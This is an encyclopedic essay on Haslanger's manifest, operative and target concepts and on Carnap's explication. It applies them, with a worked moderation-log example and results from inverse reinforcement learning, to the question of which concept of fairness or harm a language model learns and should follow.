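# Manifest, operative and target concepts: which concept of fairness or harm a language model learns, and which it should follow

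## What are the manifest, operative and target concepts?

A phrase like "the concept of fairness" may refer to a manifest, operative or target concept. The philosopher Sally Haslanger developed this distinction in a series of papers between 1995 and 2006. The *manifest concept* is the one speakers think they are applying when they use a term. The *operative concept* is the one that best captures the distinction they draw in practice. The *target concept* is the one they should be applying, given the facts and their legitimate purposes. Separating the three is useful when people sincerely believe they sort things one way, in fact sort them another way, and perhaps should sort them a third way.

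Such gaps are likely with value terms, the words people use to evaluate conduct, people or arrangements. An employer may sincerely define fair pay as equal pay for equal work, yet call any wage fair as long as nobody complains. The gap matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn words such as "fair" and "harmful" from records that contain both people's definitions and their verdicts on particular cases. The claim that a model has learned "our concept of harm" therefore leaves open whether it has learned the concept people define or the one they apply.

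### The lyrics

In *What Good Are Our Intuitions?* (2006), Haslanger explains the three concepts through a habit of her own. She sometimes objects to a song's lyrics and asks for the music to stop. She thinks she is objecting to misogynistic lyrics, but when she looks back at the songs she objected to, she finds that they are the sexually explicit ones. The two groups overlap, but a song can belong to either one without belonging to the other. Her manifest concept is therefore misogynistic lyrics, and her operative concept is sexually explicit lyrics. They differ in *extension*, the set of things to which a concept applies.

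She can't tell from either fact which songs she should object to, because that depends on her purpose in objecting. If she wants to keep contempt for women out of earshot, misogyny is the right standard and her practice has been poor. If, on reflection, she is worried about small children hearing sexual material, explicitness is the right standard and her own account of herself has been wrong. It may also be that neither standard is right and she should object to lyrics that degrade anyone. The target concept is the one she would endorse after this sort of reflection.

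She can close the gap between what she says and what she does in three ways. She can change her practice by keeping misogyny as the standard, letting the merely explicit songs play, and objecting to the polite but contemptuous ones. She can adopt the concept her practice already follows and admit that she minds explicit lyrics. Or she can revise her understanding of the original concept. She might decide that her idea of misogyny was too narrow, and that the explicit songs she stopped were misogynistic in a way she had responded to but couldn't describe. She would then keep the same word and make the same requests, and change only her account of misogyny.

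Revising one's understanding of a concept is sometimes an excuse, but it has respectable precedents. Chemists once defined an atom as the smallest indivisible particle. Haslanger (2013) points out in *Race, Intersectionality, and Method* that they kept the word when they learned that atoms have parts, because the things they had been calling atoms still formed an important group. There was no similar reason to keep "witch", because once people stopped believing in supernatural powers, they could find nothing else important that the supposed witches had in common.

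In *What Are We Talking About?*, Haslanger (2005) argues that the choice among the three repairs depends on how the target concept relates to the other two. If the target agrees with the manifest concept and people fail to live up to it, they should correct their practice. If they have been tracking something worth tracking but misdescribing it, they should improve their understanding. If they know what they are tracking but ought to be tracking something else, they should change both. A gap between the manifest and operative concepts therefore shows that something should change, but the target concept is needed to determine what.

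Whether or not people change a policy, they can keep the old term for it or introduce a new one. Haslanger regards this choice as mainly pragmatic, political and rhetorical. Some words have been tied to one policy for so long that using them for another takes real work, while others are easy to reuse.

### "Parent" and "tardy"

An operative concept is not a kind of hidden motive, though the lyrics might suggest that it is because they concern one person and her intentions. Two examples from schools illustrate this.

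The first is the word "parent", again from the 2006 paper. Many people would define a parent as a progenitor, the mother or father from whom the child descends. But when a school invites "parents" to meet the teachers, the invitation is for whoever is bringing the child up, who may be a grandmother, a stepfather or a guardian. The manifest concept is progenitor and the operative concept is primary caregiver. The gap between them is in a shared practice rather than in one speaker's psychology, and nobody is hiding anything. The target concept plausibly varies with the purpose. A school with news about a child's progress needs to reach the caregiver, while a doctor taking a family history of heart disease needs to know about the progenitors.

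The example of "tardy", the American school word for officially late, comes from Haslanger's 2005 paper. Some school districts have forms for recording tardiness, officials who look out for it, and penalties as severe as suspension, expulsion or repeating a year. The rule at her son Isaac's school was that any student who reached the classroom after the 8:25 bell was tardy. One morning when the family was running late, Isaac told her not to worry, because nobody was ever tardy on a Wednesday. His teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet on Wednesdays until after the first period, and anyone who arrived before then counted as present. So in that classroom a student was tardy after about 8:25 on four days of the week and after about 9:00 on Wednesdays. The classroom next door had a different practice.

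Haslanger privileges neither the district's explicit definition of tardiness nor the meaning implicit in the classroom's routine. She observes that insisting Isaac really was tardy, whatever his teacher wrote down, would privilege the district's definition. That definition is too rigid. A teacher might object to marking a girl tardy for coming in two minutes after the bell, while her classmates were still hanging up their coats. The classroom's rule is arbitrary because it depends on when one teacher does her paperwork. Somebody looking for the target concept would ask why students should be marked tardy at all, and which definition, combined with which policy, would best serve that purpose.

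In Isaac's classroom, the manifest concept, which people would recite, is the public, institutional one, and the operative concept, which they act on, is peculiar to that classroom. So "manifest" does not mean private, nor "operative" public. Haslanger also allows a word to have different manifest and operative concepts in different contexts. In the 2005 paper she lists several contrasts in how a term is used: institutional against local, public against idiosyncratic, explicit against implicit, what people think they are doing with a concept against what they are doing with it, and appropriate use against inappropriate. Her rough definitions there combine some of these. They describe the manifest concept as explicit, public and "intuitive", and the operative concept as implicit and hidden but nonetheless practised. The definitions at the head of this section use only the contrast between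 thought and practice, which is cleaner because a manifest or operative concept can be on either side of the other contrasts.

The gap can do serious damage when the word matters more than "tardy". Haslanger cites the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that the working principle behind the Enlightenment's talk of equality was that "all persons are equal, but only white males are persons". People could sincerely recite the manifest concept of a person while they and their laws applied a much narrower one, and reciting it helped to hide how narrow the applied concept was. A less familiar case is the word "clean", which Haslanger takes from a 2004 newspaper report about Love Canal, a site of industrial pollution in the state of New York. Federal officials had declared the area clean, although the pollutants that made it dangerous were still there. According to the report, there was no accepted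 standard, and in practice "clean" often meant still polluted, but less dangerously.

Practice can be worse than the stated meaning, so Mills and Love Canal don't show that stated meanings generally hide the truth and practice reveals it. Haslanger notes that where people have built an institution to secure justice, the injustice often lies in the local meanings that subvert it. For example, a hiring panel might have a sound written standard but habitually ignore it.

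### Three kinds of analysis

Haslanger thinks that philosophers who ask "What is X?" often talk past each other because they use the same words for different inquiries. She distinguishes three inquiries, using knowledge as her example, and the 2005 paper matches each one to one of the three concepts.

In *conceptual analysis*, a philosopher tries to work out what our concept of knowledge is, for example. The philosopher consults intuitions about particular cases and about general principles, and adjusts each in light of the other until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. This requires no empirical research, and the result is the manifest concept.

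In a *descriptive analysis* of knowledge, researchers try to find out what kind of thing, if any, people are tracking when they talk about knowledge. They start with clear examples, such as someone's knowledge that there is a pencil on the desk, a child's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4, and a physicist's knowledge that E = mc². They then investigate, usually with empirical research, what the examples have in common. The answer may surprise everybody who uses the word. The common feature can be social rather than natural. *Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) suggests that one could study human rights, citizenship or democracy in this way, by surveying what has counted as an instance and looking for a social kind that explains the grouping. Descriptive analysis aims at the operative concept, and it relies on semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings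 and community.

In *ameliorative analysis*, a theorist asks what the point is of having a concept, such as the concept of knowledge, and which concept would serve that point best. The result is the target concept. This requires value judgements, because somebody must decide which existing purposes are legitimate, and neither intuition nor a survey of usage is enough to decide that alone. At the extreme, the theorist stipulates a meaning for a new term. More often, the everyday word already serves some purpose, and the theorist proposes a concept that would serve it better.

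Haslanger's accounts of gender and race are the best-known ameliorative analyses, and they show how far the method can depart from common usage. Most people take "woman" to be an anatomical term. Haslanger asks what concept would serve a theory of sexual and racial injustice, which must, among other things, identify and explain persistent inequalities between males and females. She therefore defines women, roughly, as people who are socially subordinated because others take their bodies to show a female role in reproduction, and men as people who are socially privileged because others take their bodies to show a male one. She accepts that a fully just society would contain males and females but no men or women in this sense.

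The philosopher Jennifer Saul objected that people do not use the words this way, that Haslanger's definition excludes any woman who is not subordinate, and that for some good political purposes one would want to leave subordination out of the definition. In her 2013 reply, Haslanger allowed that the last point remained open. She emphasised subordination because she believed that making injustice vivid would best serve justice, but she admitted that she lacked the empirical research to show it. A claim about a target concept is partly a prediction about what will happen if people adopt it, and that prediction can be false.

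Haslanger combines the three inquiries with what she calls genealogy, a history of how a concept and the practices around it have shaped each other. She thinks proposals to improve a concept lose touch with reality if they are made without knowing that history. She expects the three concepts often to coincide, in which case people are using the concept they think they are using, and it is the one they should use. A gap between the concepts therefore has to be established for each word, which requires showing, for instance, that uses that don't fit the manifest concept are not simply mistakes in applying it.

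### The history of the terms, and Carnap's explication

Haslanger introduced the contrast between manifest and operative concepts in *Ontology and Social Construction* (1995). In her 2000 paper, she set out the three inquiries but called the third one "analytical". In 2005 she renamed it "ameliorative", because "analytical" was already the name of the philosophical tradition she worked in, and added the target concept to the other two. She added the examples of the lyrics and the parents in 2006.

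In her 2013 reply, Haslanger wrote that her aim had always been to say what race and gender are, and that sorting her projects by the kind of concept they investigated had obscured this and was "confusing". This criticism counts against the idea that each inquiry is about a separate concept. But what people say they are doing, what they do and what they should do can still differ, and the rest of this discussion relies only on that. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) divided amelioration itself into an epistemic form and a semantic form. Roughly, in the first, people come to understand better what a word already picks out, and in the second, they change what it picks out.

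Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, had earlier called the deliberate improvement of a concept *explication*. In 1950 he described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He named the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he wanted the explicatum to be exact, similar to the old concept in many of its uses, fruitful in further theory and, once it met those demands, as simple as possible. The new concept did not have to cover exactly the same things as the old one. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, though whales had been clear examples of fish in ordinary speech, because the narrower concept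 was more useful to biology.

Carnap's work on confirmation shows the procedure. When scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, they may mean either of two things. E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some chosen threshold, and *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. If a medical test result raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 10 per cent, and the threshold is 50 per cent, the result confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely. Distinguishing the two senses let Carnap avoid a paradox in which every hypothesis seemed to confirm every other. The two definitions serve different purposes and neither is the correct one, which Carnap thought was true of explications generally.

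Ameliorative analysis, like Carnap's explication, judges a concept by how well it serves a purpose and allows its extension to change. Carnap was thinking chiefly of scientific purposes, while Haslanger includes the pursuit of justice. Carnap also starts from a single inexact concept, whereas Haslanger starts from two, the concept people think they are using and the one they actually use.

Carnap and Haslanger both face the complaint that replacing a concept only changes the subject and does not solve the philosophical problem. Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, made this complaint to Carnap, who replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when someone states them exactly. That seems right about confirmation but less convincing about fairness. A worker's grievance over unfair pay does not usually come from vague language, and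 a sharper definition may not resolve it. Haslanger's reply is more modest. She says ordinary concepts are vague enough to be stretched or shrunk, and a theorist may keep the old word if it still performs its central functions, such as helping to explain the core phenomena people used it to describe. She adds a political condition on the goals and effects of the change, but concedes that this condition is much harder to state in general terms.

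### How developers train a language model

A language model learns to use words in two broad phases. In *pretraining*, developers train it on a vast collection of text to predict the next piece, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces. The training program then slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so that the piece that actually follows becomes more probable. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The text includes dictionaries and moral philosophy, where people say what fairness is, and court judgments, news reports and family quarrels, where they call particular things unfair.

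*Post-training* then shapes how the model answers. One common method uses human feedback. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers train a second model on many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Another method uses a document of written principles for how the model should behave. A model, often a copy of the one in training, criticises or ranks answers against these principles, and the developers train the language model on the results. Many developers use both methods.

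Running text, definitions, labels and comparisons between answers are all *usage data*, records of people using a term. They may reflect the manifest concept, the operative concept, or a mixture of the two. Written principles add a developer's statement of what the model ought to do, which may not match how anyone applies the principles. Which of the three concepts does a language model acquire for words such as "fairness" and "harm", and which should alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions and values people want them to have, aim at? The answers may differ, because a model could perfectly reproduce a human practice that should not be reproduced.

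## How can an operative concept be told from a pattern of mistakes?

When people's verdicts don't fit the concept they profess, they may be applying a different concept, or they may be applying the professed one badly. Suppose a school secretary misreads an old address list and sends the invitation for "parents" to a pupil's former neighbour. In her notes on the distinction, Haslanger allows that a simple mistake like this need not reveal a new concept, provided that people's practice still tracks the nearest *objective type*, a set of things with more unity than an arbitrary collection. The school's invitations still track primary caregivers, so its operative concept of a parent hasn't expanded to include former neighbours.

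Operative concepts vary with context, so verdicts that look erratic when an investigator pools them may be quite regular within each setting, as they were in Isaac's classroom and the one next door. It is easy to attribute one stray invitation to a mistake and a teacher's weekly routine to an operative concept, but harder to classify large, regular deviations that nobody has announced or explained.

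### The moderators' log

Suppose a website's rule requires moderators to remove threats of injury. The moderators review 100 threats, 200 insults and 700 other posts. They remove 95 of the threats, 150 of the insults and 7 of the other posts. What concept are they applying?

One way to tell is to count the decisions that each candidate concept doesn't fit. "Threat" doesn't fit the 5 threats they left up or the 157 other posts they took down, for a total of 162 misfits. "Threat or insult" has only 62, because it fits the 150 removed insults but not the 50 that stayed up. Suppose the 150 removed insults turn out to be exactly those that target immigrants. "Threat, or insult to immigrants" then has only 12 misfits.

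| Candidate concept | Misfits among threats | Misfits among insults | Misfits among other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 5 | 150 | 7 | 162 |
| Threat or insult | 5 | 50 | 7 | 62 |
| Threat, or insult to immigrants | 5 | 0 | 7 | 12 |

The concept "threat, or insult to immigrants" fits the moderators' decisions best by a wide margin. But the moderators may instead be applying "threat", as the rule requires, and regularly mistaking insults to immigrants for threats. Both accounts give the same probability of removal for every kind of post: 95 per cent for a threat, 100 per cent for an insult to immigrants, zero for any other insult and 1 per cent for anything else. They differ only in whether they count the 150 removed insults to immigrants as applications of the concept or as errors. Another million decisions in the same proportions would not favour either account, and a program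 trained to predict the moderators' decisions would do equally well whichever was true.

The log rules out a uniform error. The moderators wrongly removed 1 per cent of the 700 harmless posts. If they were applying "threat" and were equally careless with insults, they would have removed about 2 of the 200 insults. They could still be making a selective mistake, and such mistakes are common enough. For example, their training might have used hostile posts about immigrants as its only examples of threats.

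Fit can't be the only test, because the concept "one of these 252 removed posts" fits the removals perfectly. It also turns every slip into a correct decision and gives no guidance about the next post. To exclude it, an investigator has to require some unity in a concept and decide how much. "Threat, or insult to immigrants" looks like two things joined by an "or", which counts against it. But these might be the posts that make advertisers complain, and the moderators might have learned to remove whatever loses the site money. In that case the posts would have a social unity, and a concept would explain their removal. If instead a faulty filter had been marking insults to immigrants as threats, and tired moderators had been clicking "agree", the removal of those insults would more likely be a mistake.

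The investigator also needs a standard for what counts as an error, which the log of decisions doesn't provide. All 150 removals of insults are errors under the written rule, but none are errors by the standard of the moderators' own practice.

The choice of starting cases can also affect the answer. In *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, Diaz-Leon (2012) points out that the clearest examples of parents are probably all progenitors, so a descriptive analysis that started from them would lead back to the biological concept. She would instead ask whom speakers would classify as parents across many actual and possible cases, which brings in the stepfathers and grandmothers. In the moderators' log, someone who starts from the 95 removed threats will see the removals of insults as mistakes, while someone who starts from all 252 removals will notice that most of them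 are insults.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

AI researchers met the same problem when they tried to get machines to learn what people want by watching their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise its total score from a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, but the method usually assumes that they choose well apart from some random noise.

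*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that behaviour alone is not enough to tell preferences from errors of reasoning. It describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's good sense and biases. The resulting behaviour is the policy π = p(R). An observer knows π and wants to recover p and R.

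Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. So no behaviour rules out any preference. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including all the possible cases in Diaz-Leon's survey.

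This theorem applies to the moderators. The situations are posts, and the actions are "remove" and "keep". For any concept, let R be 1 for removing a post that falls under the concept or keeping one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The planner then represents how competently the moderators apply the concept, including the effects of their haste and prejudices. Whatever concept one picks, even "recipe", some pattern of mistakes in applying it would produce exactly this log.

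The natural reply is that nobody would believe in moderators who were trying to remove recipes and failing in just this way, so the observer should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann anticipated this, and most of their paper argues that simplicity isn't enough. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Then they construct three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

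- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants only to do exactly what π prescribes, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always fails.

For the log, these would be moderators who act by reflex without a concept, moderators whose concept is just the list of posts they removed, and moderators who are trying to keep every post they remove.

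All three explanations are short. A program that contains any correct p and R can compute π by applying p to R, and a few more lines turn π into each absurd explanation. If those lines add at most a small length c, each absurd explanation is at most c longer than the simplest possible one. We can also reverse a sensible explanation by defining a planner −p such that −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), which is π again. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

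Armstrong and Mindermann proved both of these claims for any programming language that can express the necessary steps briefly. They only conjectured that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argued that a sensible explanation must specify how strong every bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also assume an answer wherever people and cultures disagree about what is rational. And thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple method for finding such an explanation.

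These arguments make it plausible that a sensible explanation is long. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the preferences and biases that produced it might be the shortest way to describe it. The right explanation would then be simpler than the three absurd ones, but by no more than c. Choosing a different programming language could reverse so small a difference. The case against relying on simplicity is therefore strongest for reversed preferences.

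Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer one account of the moderators over the other. One account is that they apply the concept "threat, or insult to immigrants" almost perfectly. The other is that they apply "threat" but mistake insults to immigrants for threats. The two accounts are about equally long, because both have to mention insults to immigrants, either in the concept or in the error.

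### What further assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) denied that the result amounts to radical scepticism. If things go well, he wrote, a few labelled examples of biases might be enough to teach a program to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences, instead of treating the writing of them as more behaviour to predict. If things go badly, preferences and biases are so entangled that the program goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. His example is anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later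 judgement, which he thinks is formally very close to a taste.

Prior knowledge about a person is a modest assumption of this kind. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper called Ben who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may have misread the can and want tuna. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. Similarly, it would help to know that the moderators had objected to a proposed ban on insults. But someone had to learn that Ben hates anchovies from other things he said or did, and interpreting those requires assumptions too.

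Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, show how a wrong assumption can do harm. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who assumes instead that she overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night.

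"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" uses data to learn how a person plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. To escape the impossibility result, it assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the true rewards in some of the tasks. It tests both versions on simulated agents that have built-in biases and move around a small grid. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than relying on a wrong assumption about it, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was inaccurate enough to outweigh the benefit.

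Both versions have counterparts in moderation. To imitate tasks with known rewards, the site could mix posts with uncontested answers into the queue. If the moderators get nearly all of these right, general incompetence can't explain the 150 removed insults. They may still misjudge insults in particular, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The assumption that people are close to optimal favours "threat, or insult to immigrants", which makes 988 of the 1,000 decisions correct, over "threat", which makes 838 correct. But if pushed to its limit, the assumption favours a list of the 252 removed posts, which makes all 1,000 correct. The assumption therefore needs a limit, and the log doesn't show where to set it.

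A more specific theory of error can do better, if it is true. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a known bias is informative. A rational person keeps away from a dangerous hole whichever way the larger reward lies, so his behaviour doesn't show which reward is larger. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward he prefers, which reveals his preference. *More Than Irrational* (2025) likewise explains irrational behaviour by assuming an imperfect memory, but concedes that the memory model in its experiments is probably too simple for realistic people.

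A nearly correct theory of people's errors may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild mistakes in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large mistakes in the inferred reward function. Even a correct theory leaves some ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the same behaviour is consistent with a family of reward functions that differ in the value they attach to being in particular situations, with later rewards adjusted to compensate.

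The method has been useful despite this problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) still count the problem among the basic challenges in both economics and machine learning, but they also describe how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Researchers can fairly safely assume that drivers mostly take routes they like. They can't as safely assume that moderators mostly judge insults correctly, because whether the moderators are making mistakes is what is in dispute.

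Observers can also misread other people by assuming that they share the observers' concepts. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) showed that ignoring the concepts a person uses can lead to systematic errors about what the person values. They proposed inferring concepts and values together, and their experiments suggested that people do this when interpreting others' actions. For example, if the moderators count as a threat anything that makes people afraid to leave home, their removals may express the same concern for safety as the written rule.

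### Evidence from outside the log

Two accounts that fit the log equally well may predict different behaviour under other conditions, so an investigator can change the conditions and observe what happens. The result is still only more behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. The result favours one account over the other only if we assume something about how people treat their own mistakes. Most of us make such assumptions, and they are reasonable within limits.

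The simplest approach is to show a moderator an insult she removed, alongside the rule, and ask whether she stands by her decision. If she says she misread the post and restores it, she probably made a mistake. If she says that such posts obviously have to go, she is probably applying a different concept. This inference depends on people recognising a mistake when they see the rule and the case together. But she may back down only because her manager is asking, or refuse out of stubbornness. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their minds, but that alone doesn't tell us whether they had corrected a mistake or given up a considered view.

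Matched cases are better for finding out what the moderators are responding to. In the original log, the insults to immigrants might also have been the crudest or the ones that drew the most complaints. An investigator can write pairs of posts that are identical except that one targets immigrants and the other targets cyclists. If moderators remove only the posts about immigrants, the target is making the difference, but this could be because of the concept they apply or because prejudice distorts their reading. Posts with the same wording may also differ in meaning. "You won't last long round here" may be a jeer at a cyclist but a threat to an immigrant in a town where people have attacked immigrants. Moderators who remove only the second may be applying "threat" correctly, using knowledge of the town that the investigator lacks.

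Moderators who see both posts side by side may notice the inconsistency and correct it. Restoring the post about immigrants would suggest that their concept is "threat", while removing the one about cyclists as well would suggest "threat or insult". Their verdicts could depend on the order in which the posts are presented, since Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If they do, the moderators may have no settled concept to discover.

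Extra care can expose mistakes caused by haste. Suppose the moderators get twice as long for the same posts and remove only 20 insults, all aimed at immigrants, while their other decisions stay the same. "Threat" now fails to match 32 decisions and "threat, or insult to immigrants" fails to match 142, so most of the earlier removals look like mistakes. If the moderators instead remove the same 150 insults despite the extra time, haste wasn't the cause, but a systematic bias still could be. Paying for accuracy also requires someone to decide which answers earn the bonus. If the bonus rewards following the written rule, the moderators have a reason to learn that rule, and their new decisions may be weak evidence of the concept they applied before.

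Another test is to compare what people do with what they approve of. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested that preferences stay the same between the two but many biases, such as racial bias, do not, so a difference points to a bias. Moderators would show such a difference if they removed insults to immigrants but objected when reviewing a colleague's identical removals. The comparison would miss a bias that affects both doing and approving. Approval may also follow the manifest concept, the one people think they are applying, so treating approval as the less biased guide assumes that their practice is the mistake.

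Haslanger's point about context complicates all these comparisons. A moderator who removes insults to immigrants on a busy shift but leaves them up under review may be applying a different concept of a threat in each setting, rather than correcting a mistake. Her verdicts under review would then be poor evidence of the concept she used on the shift, and the original log would still be the best record of it.

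## Which of the three concepts does a value word mean?

Suppose an employer defines fair pay as equal pay for equal work, but in practice calls any wage fair as long as nobody complains. He asks a chatbot to propose fair salaries for his staff. What he has asked for depends on what "fair" means. If it means what he thinks it means, the chatbot should propose the same salary for everyone who does the same job. If it means what he uses it to mean in practice, the chatbot should look for the lowest salaries his staff will accept without complaint. If both his definition and his use of the word are wrong, the chatbot has to work out what fair pay is, and its proposal may surprise him.

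A developer who tells a model to be fair or to avoid harm is in the employer's position. We can know which concept people profess and which they apply, and still not know what the developer has asked for, because that depends on which of the two, if either, gives the word its meaning.

### Water, arthritis and objective types

In the 1970s several philosophers argued that what a word means often depends on more than what the speaker has in mind, a view that became known as semantic externalism. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When chemists later found the formula, they discovered that water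 was H₂O and did not give the word a new meaning, as Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*.

In Putnam's story, a word's meaning depends on the speaker's physical surroundings, but in Tyler Burge's it depends on how other people use the word. Burge's patient believes that she has arthritis in her thigh. She is wrong, because her community uses "arthritis" only for ailments of the joints. If she had the same aches and the same thoughts in a community whose doctors also used the word for ailments like hers, she would be right.

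Haslanger thinks the same thing can happen wherever there are objective types. Speakers fix on some clear examples, and their word then applies to everything of the same type, even if none of them can say what the type is. Human beings who are exactly six feet tall form a natural type, and high-school graduates form a social one. Both types are objective because what their members have in common is a fact about the members, not about whoever classifies them. The things on Haslanger's desk also form a type, though a weak one. She mentions responsibility and autonomy as ethical subjects that one could investigate in this way. If "fair" works like this, it applies to whatever shares the right feature with clear examples of fairness, and most people could be mistaken about what that feature is.

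However, clear examples usually belong to several types at once. The clearest examples of fair pay are probably both equal and free of complaints, so they fit both the concept the employer professes and the one he applies. Haslanger suggests that we can specify what kind of type we are looking for or, failing that, choose the shared type with the highest degree of objectivity. That works well enough for water, where the chemical type is the obvious choice. It is much less clear whether equal wages have more unity as a group than wages nobody complains about.

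### Does a new account of fairness change the subject?

The simplest answer is that a value word means the manifest concept. On this view, anyone who offers a different account has changed the subject. Eklund, in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, illustrates the worry with the old joke that calling a dog's tail a leg doesn't give the dog five legs. If a worker complains that her pay is unfair, and a philosopher proposes a new sense of "fair" in which her pay is fair, the philosopher has not answered her complaint.

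But not every new account is of that kind. Eklund distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, which is roughly a theory of the thing in question. People often change their conceptions without necessarily changing the concept. Haslanger imagines a community in which many people think "evergreen" means a plant with needles. They are mistaken, because hollies and rhododendrons are also evergreens. Gardeners there use the word for plants that stay green all winter, and there are good reasons to have a word for those. A gardener who corrects the others is still talking about evergreens. So a manifest concept can be a mistake about what a word means.

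The idea that a word means the operative concept is harder to accept in another of Haslanger's examples than in the evergreen case. An "incomplete" is a provisional mark for a student who has not finished a course, and her university's rule was that students had to submit 80 per cent of the work to get one. Suppose professors often grant incompletes to students who have submitted less, while each believes the others keep to the rule. Strict professors will say these incompletes were errors, while accommodating ones will say that the practice determines what an incomplete is and that the strict ones are living in a fantasy. Externalism can't settle this, since each side can start from clear examples and extend the word to everything of the same type. They disagree about which cases are the clear examples and which are the errors, just as two investigators might about the moderators' log.

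Diaz-Leon doubts that social words resemble Putnam's and Burge's examples. With "water", she argues, speakers have a description that they can find by reflection, something like "the clear, odourless stuff in rivers and lakes", and chemists then find out what satisfies it. "Parent" doesn't work this way. The school's staff are simply confused about which concept they are applying; they don't use "progenitor" as a description that caregivers turn out to satisfy. They also differ from Burge's patient, who can't discover how doctors use "arthritis" by thinking about it, whereas a teacher can easily notice that she has been inviting grandmothers. Haslanger might answer that social theory can take the place of chemistry. Diaz-Leon replies that the theorist would still need speakers' intuitions, first to choose the examples and then to decide which of the types those examples share is relevant.

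This is an objection to Haslanger's method more than to her conclusion. Diaz-Leon agrees that "parent" in the school's letters refers to caregivers, and denies only that finding this out takes an empirical investigation. For "fair", an investigation might sometimes be necessary. The employer could probably notice on his own that he approves of any wage nobody contests. But if a whole industry is quicker to call a wage fair when women earn it, it may be that no one would notice without statistics.

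### A meaning that speakers only partly grasp

It could also be that people only partly understand what they mean by "fair", and that their definitions and verdicts are both attempts to capture it. There are precedents outside ethics. Leibniz tried to define the limit of a series, and his early efforts failed. When later mathematicians succeeded, it was natural to think they had defined what he had in mind all along, though he could not have said what it was.

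The best argument for this view comes from how people argue. Derek Ball makes it in a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020), using the dispute about same-sex marriage. Suppose the two sides had different concepts: marriage₁, which excludes same-sex couples by definition, and marriage₂, which admits them. An opponent says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If he means marriage₁, his remark may be true, but it has no bearing on what the other side believes about marriage₂. If he means marriage₂, it is obviously false. Either way, supporters of same-sex marriage would have no reason to answer it. Yet they feel they have to, and they point out that elderly couples can marry. This exchange makes very little sense unless both sides are talking about marriage.

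Ball considers the reply that the dispute is really about how to use a word. People do sometimes argue in this way. If a newcomer to an Antarctic research station asks whether this is cold, and a colleague points at the thermometer and says "This isn't cold", she is telling him how people at the station use "cold", since he can already read the temperature. But Ball doesn't see how a remark about the purpose of marriage would help anyone decide between two uses of "marriage".

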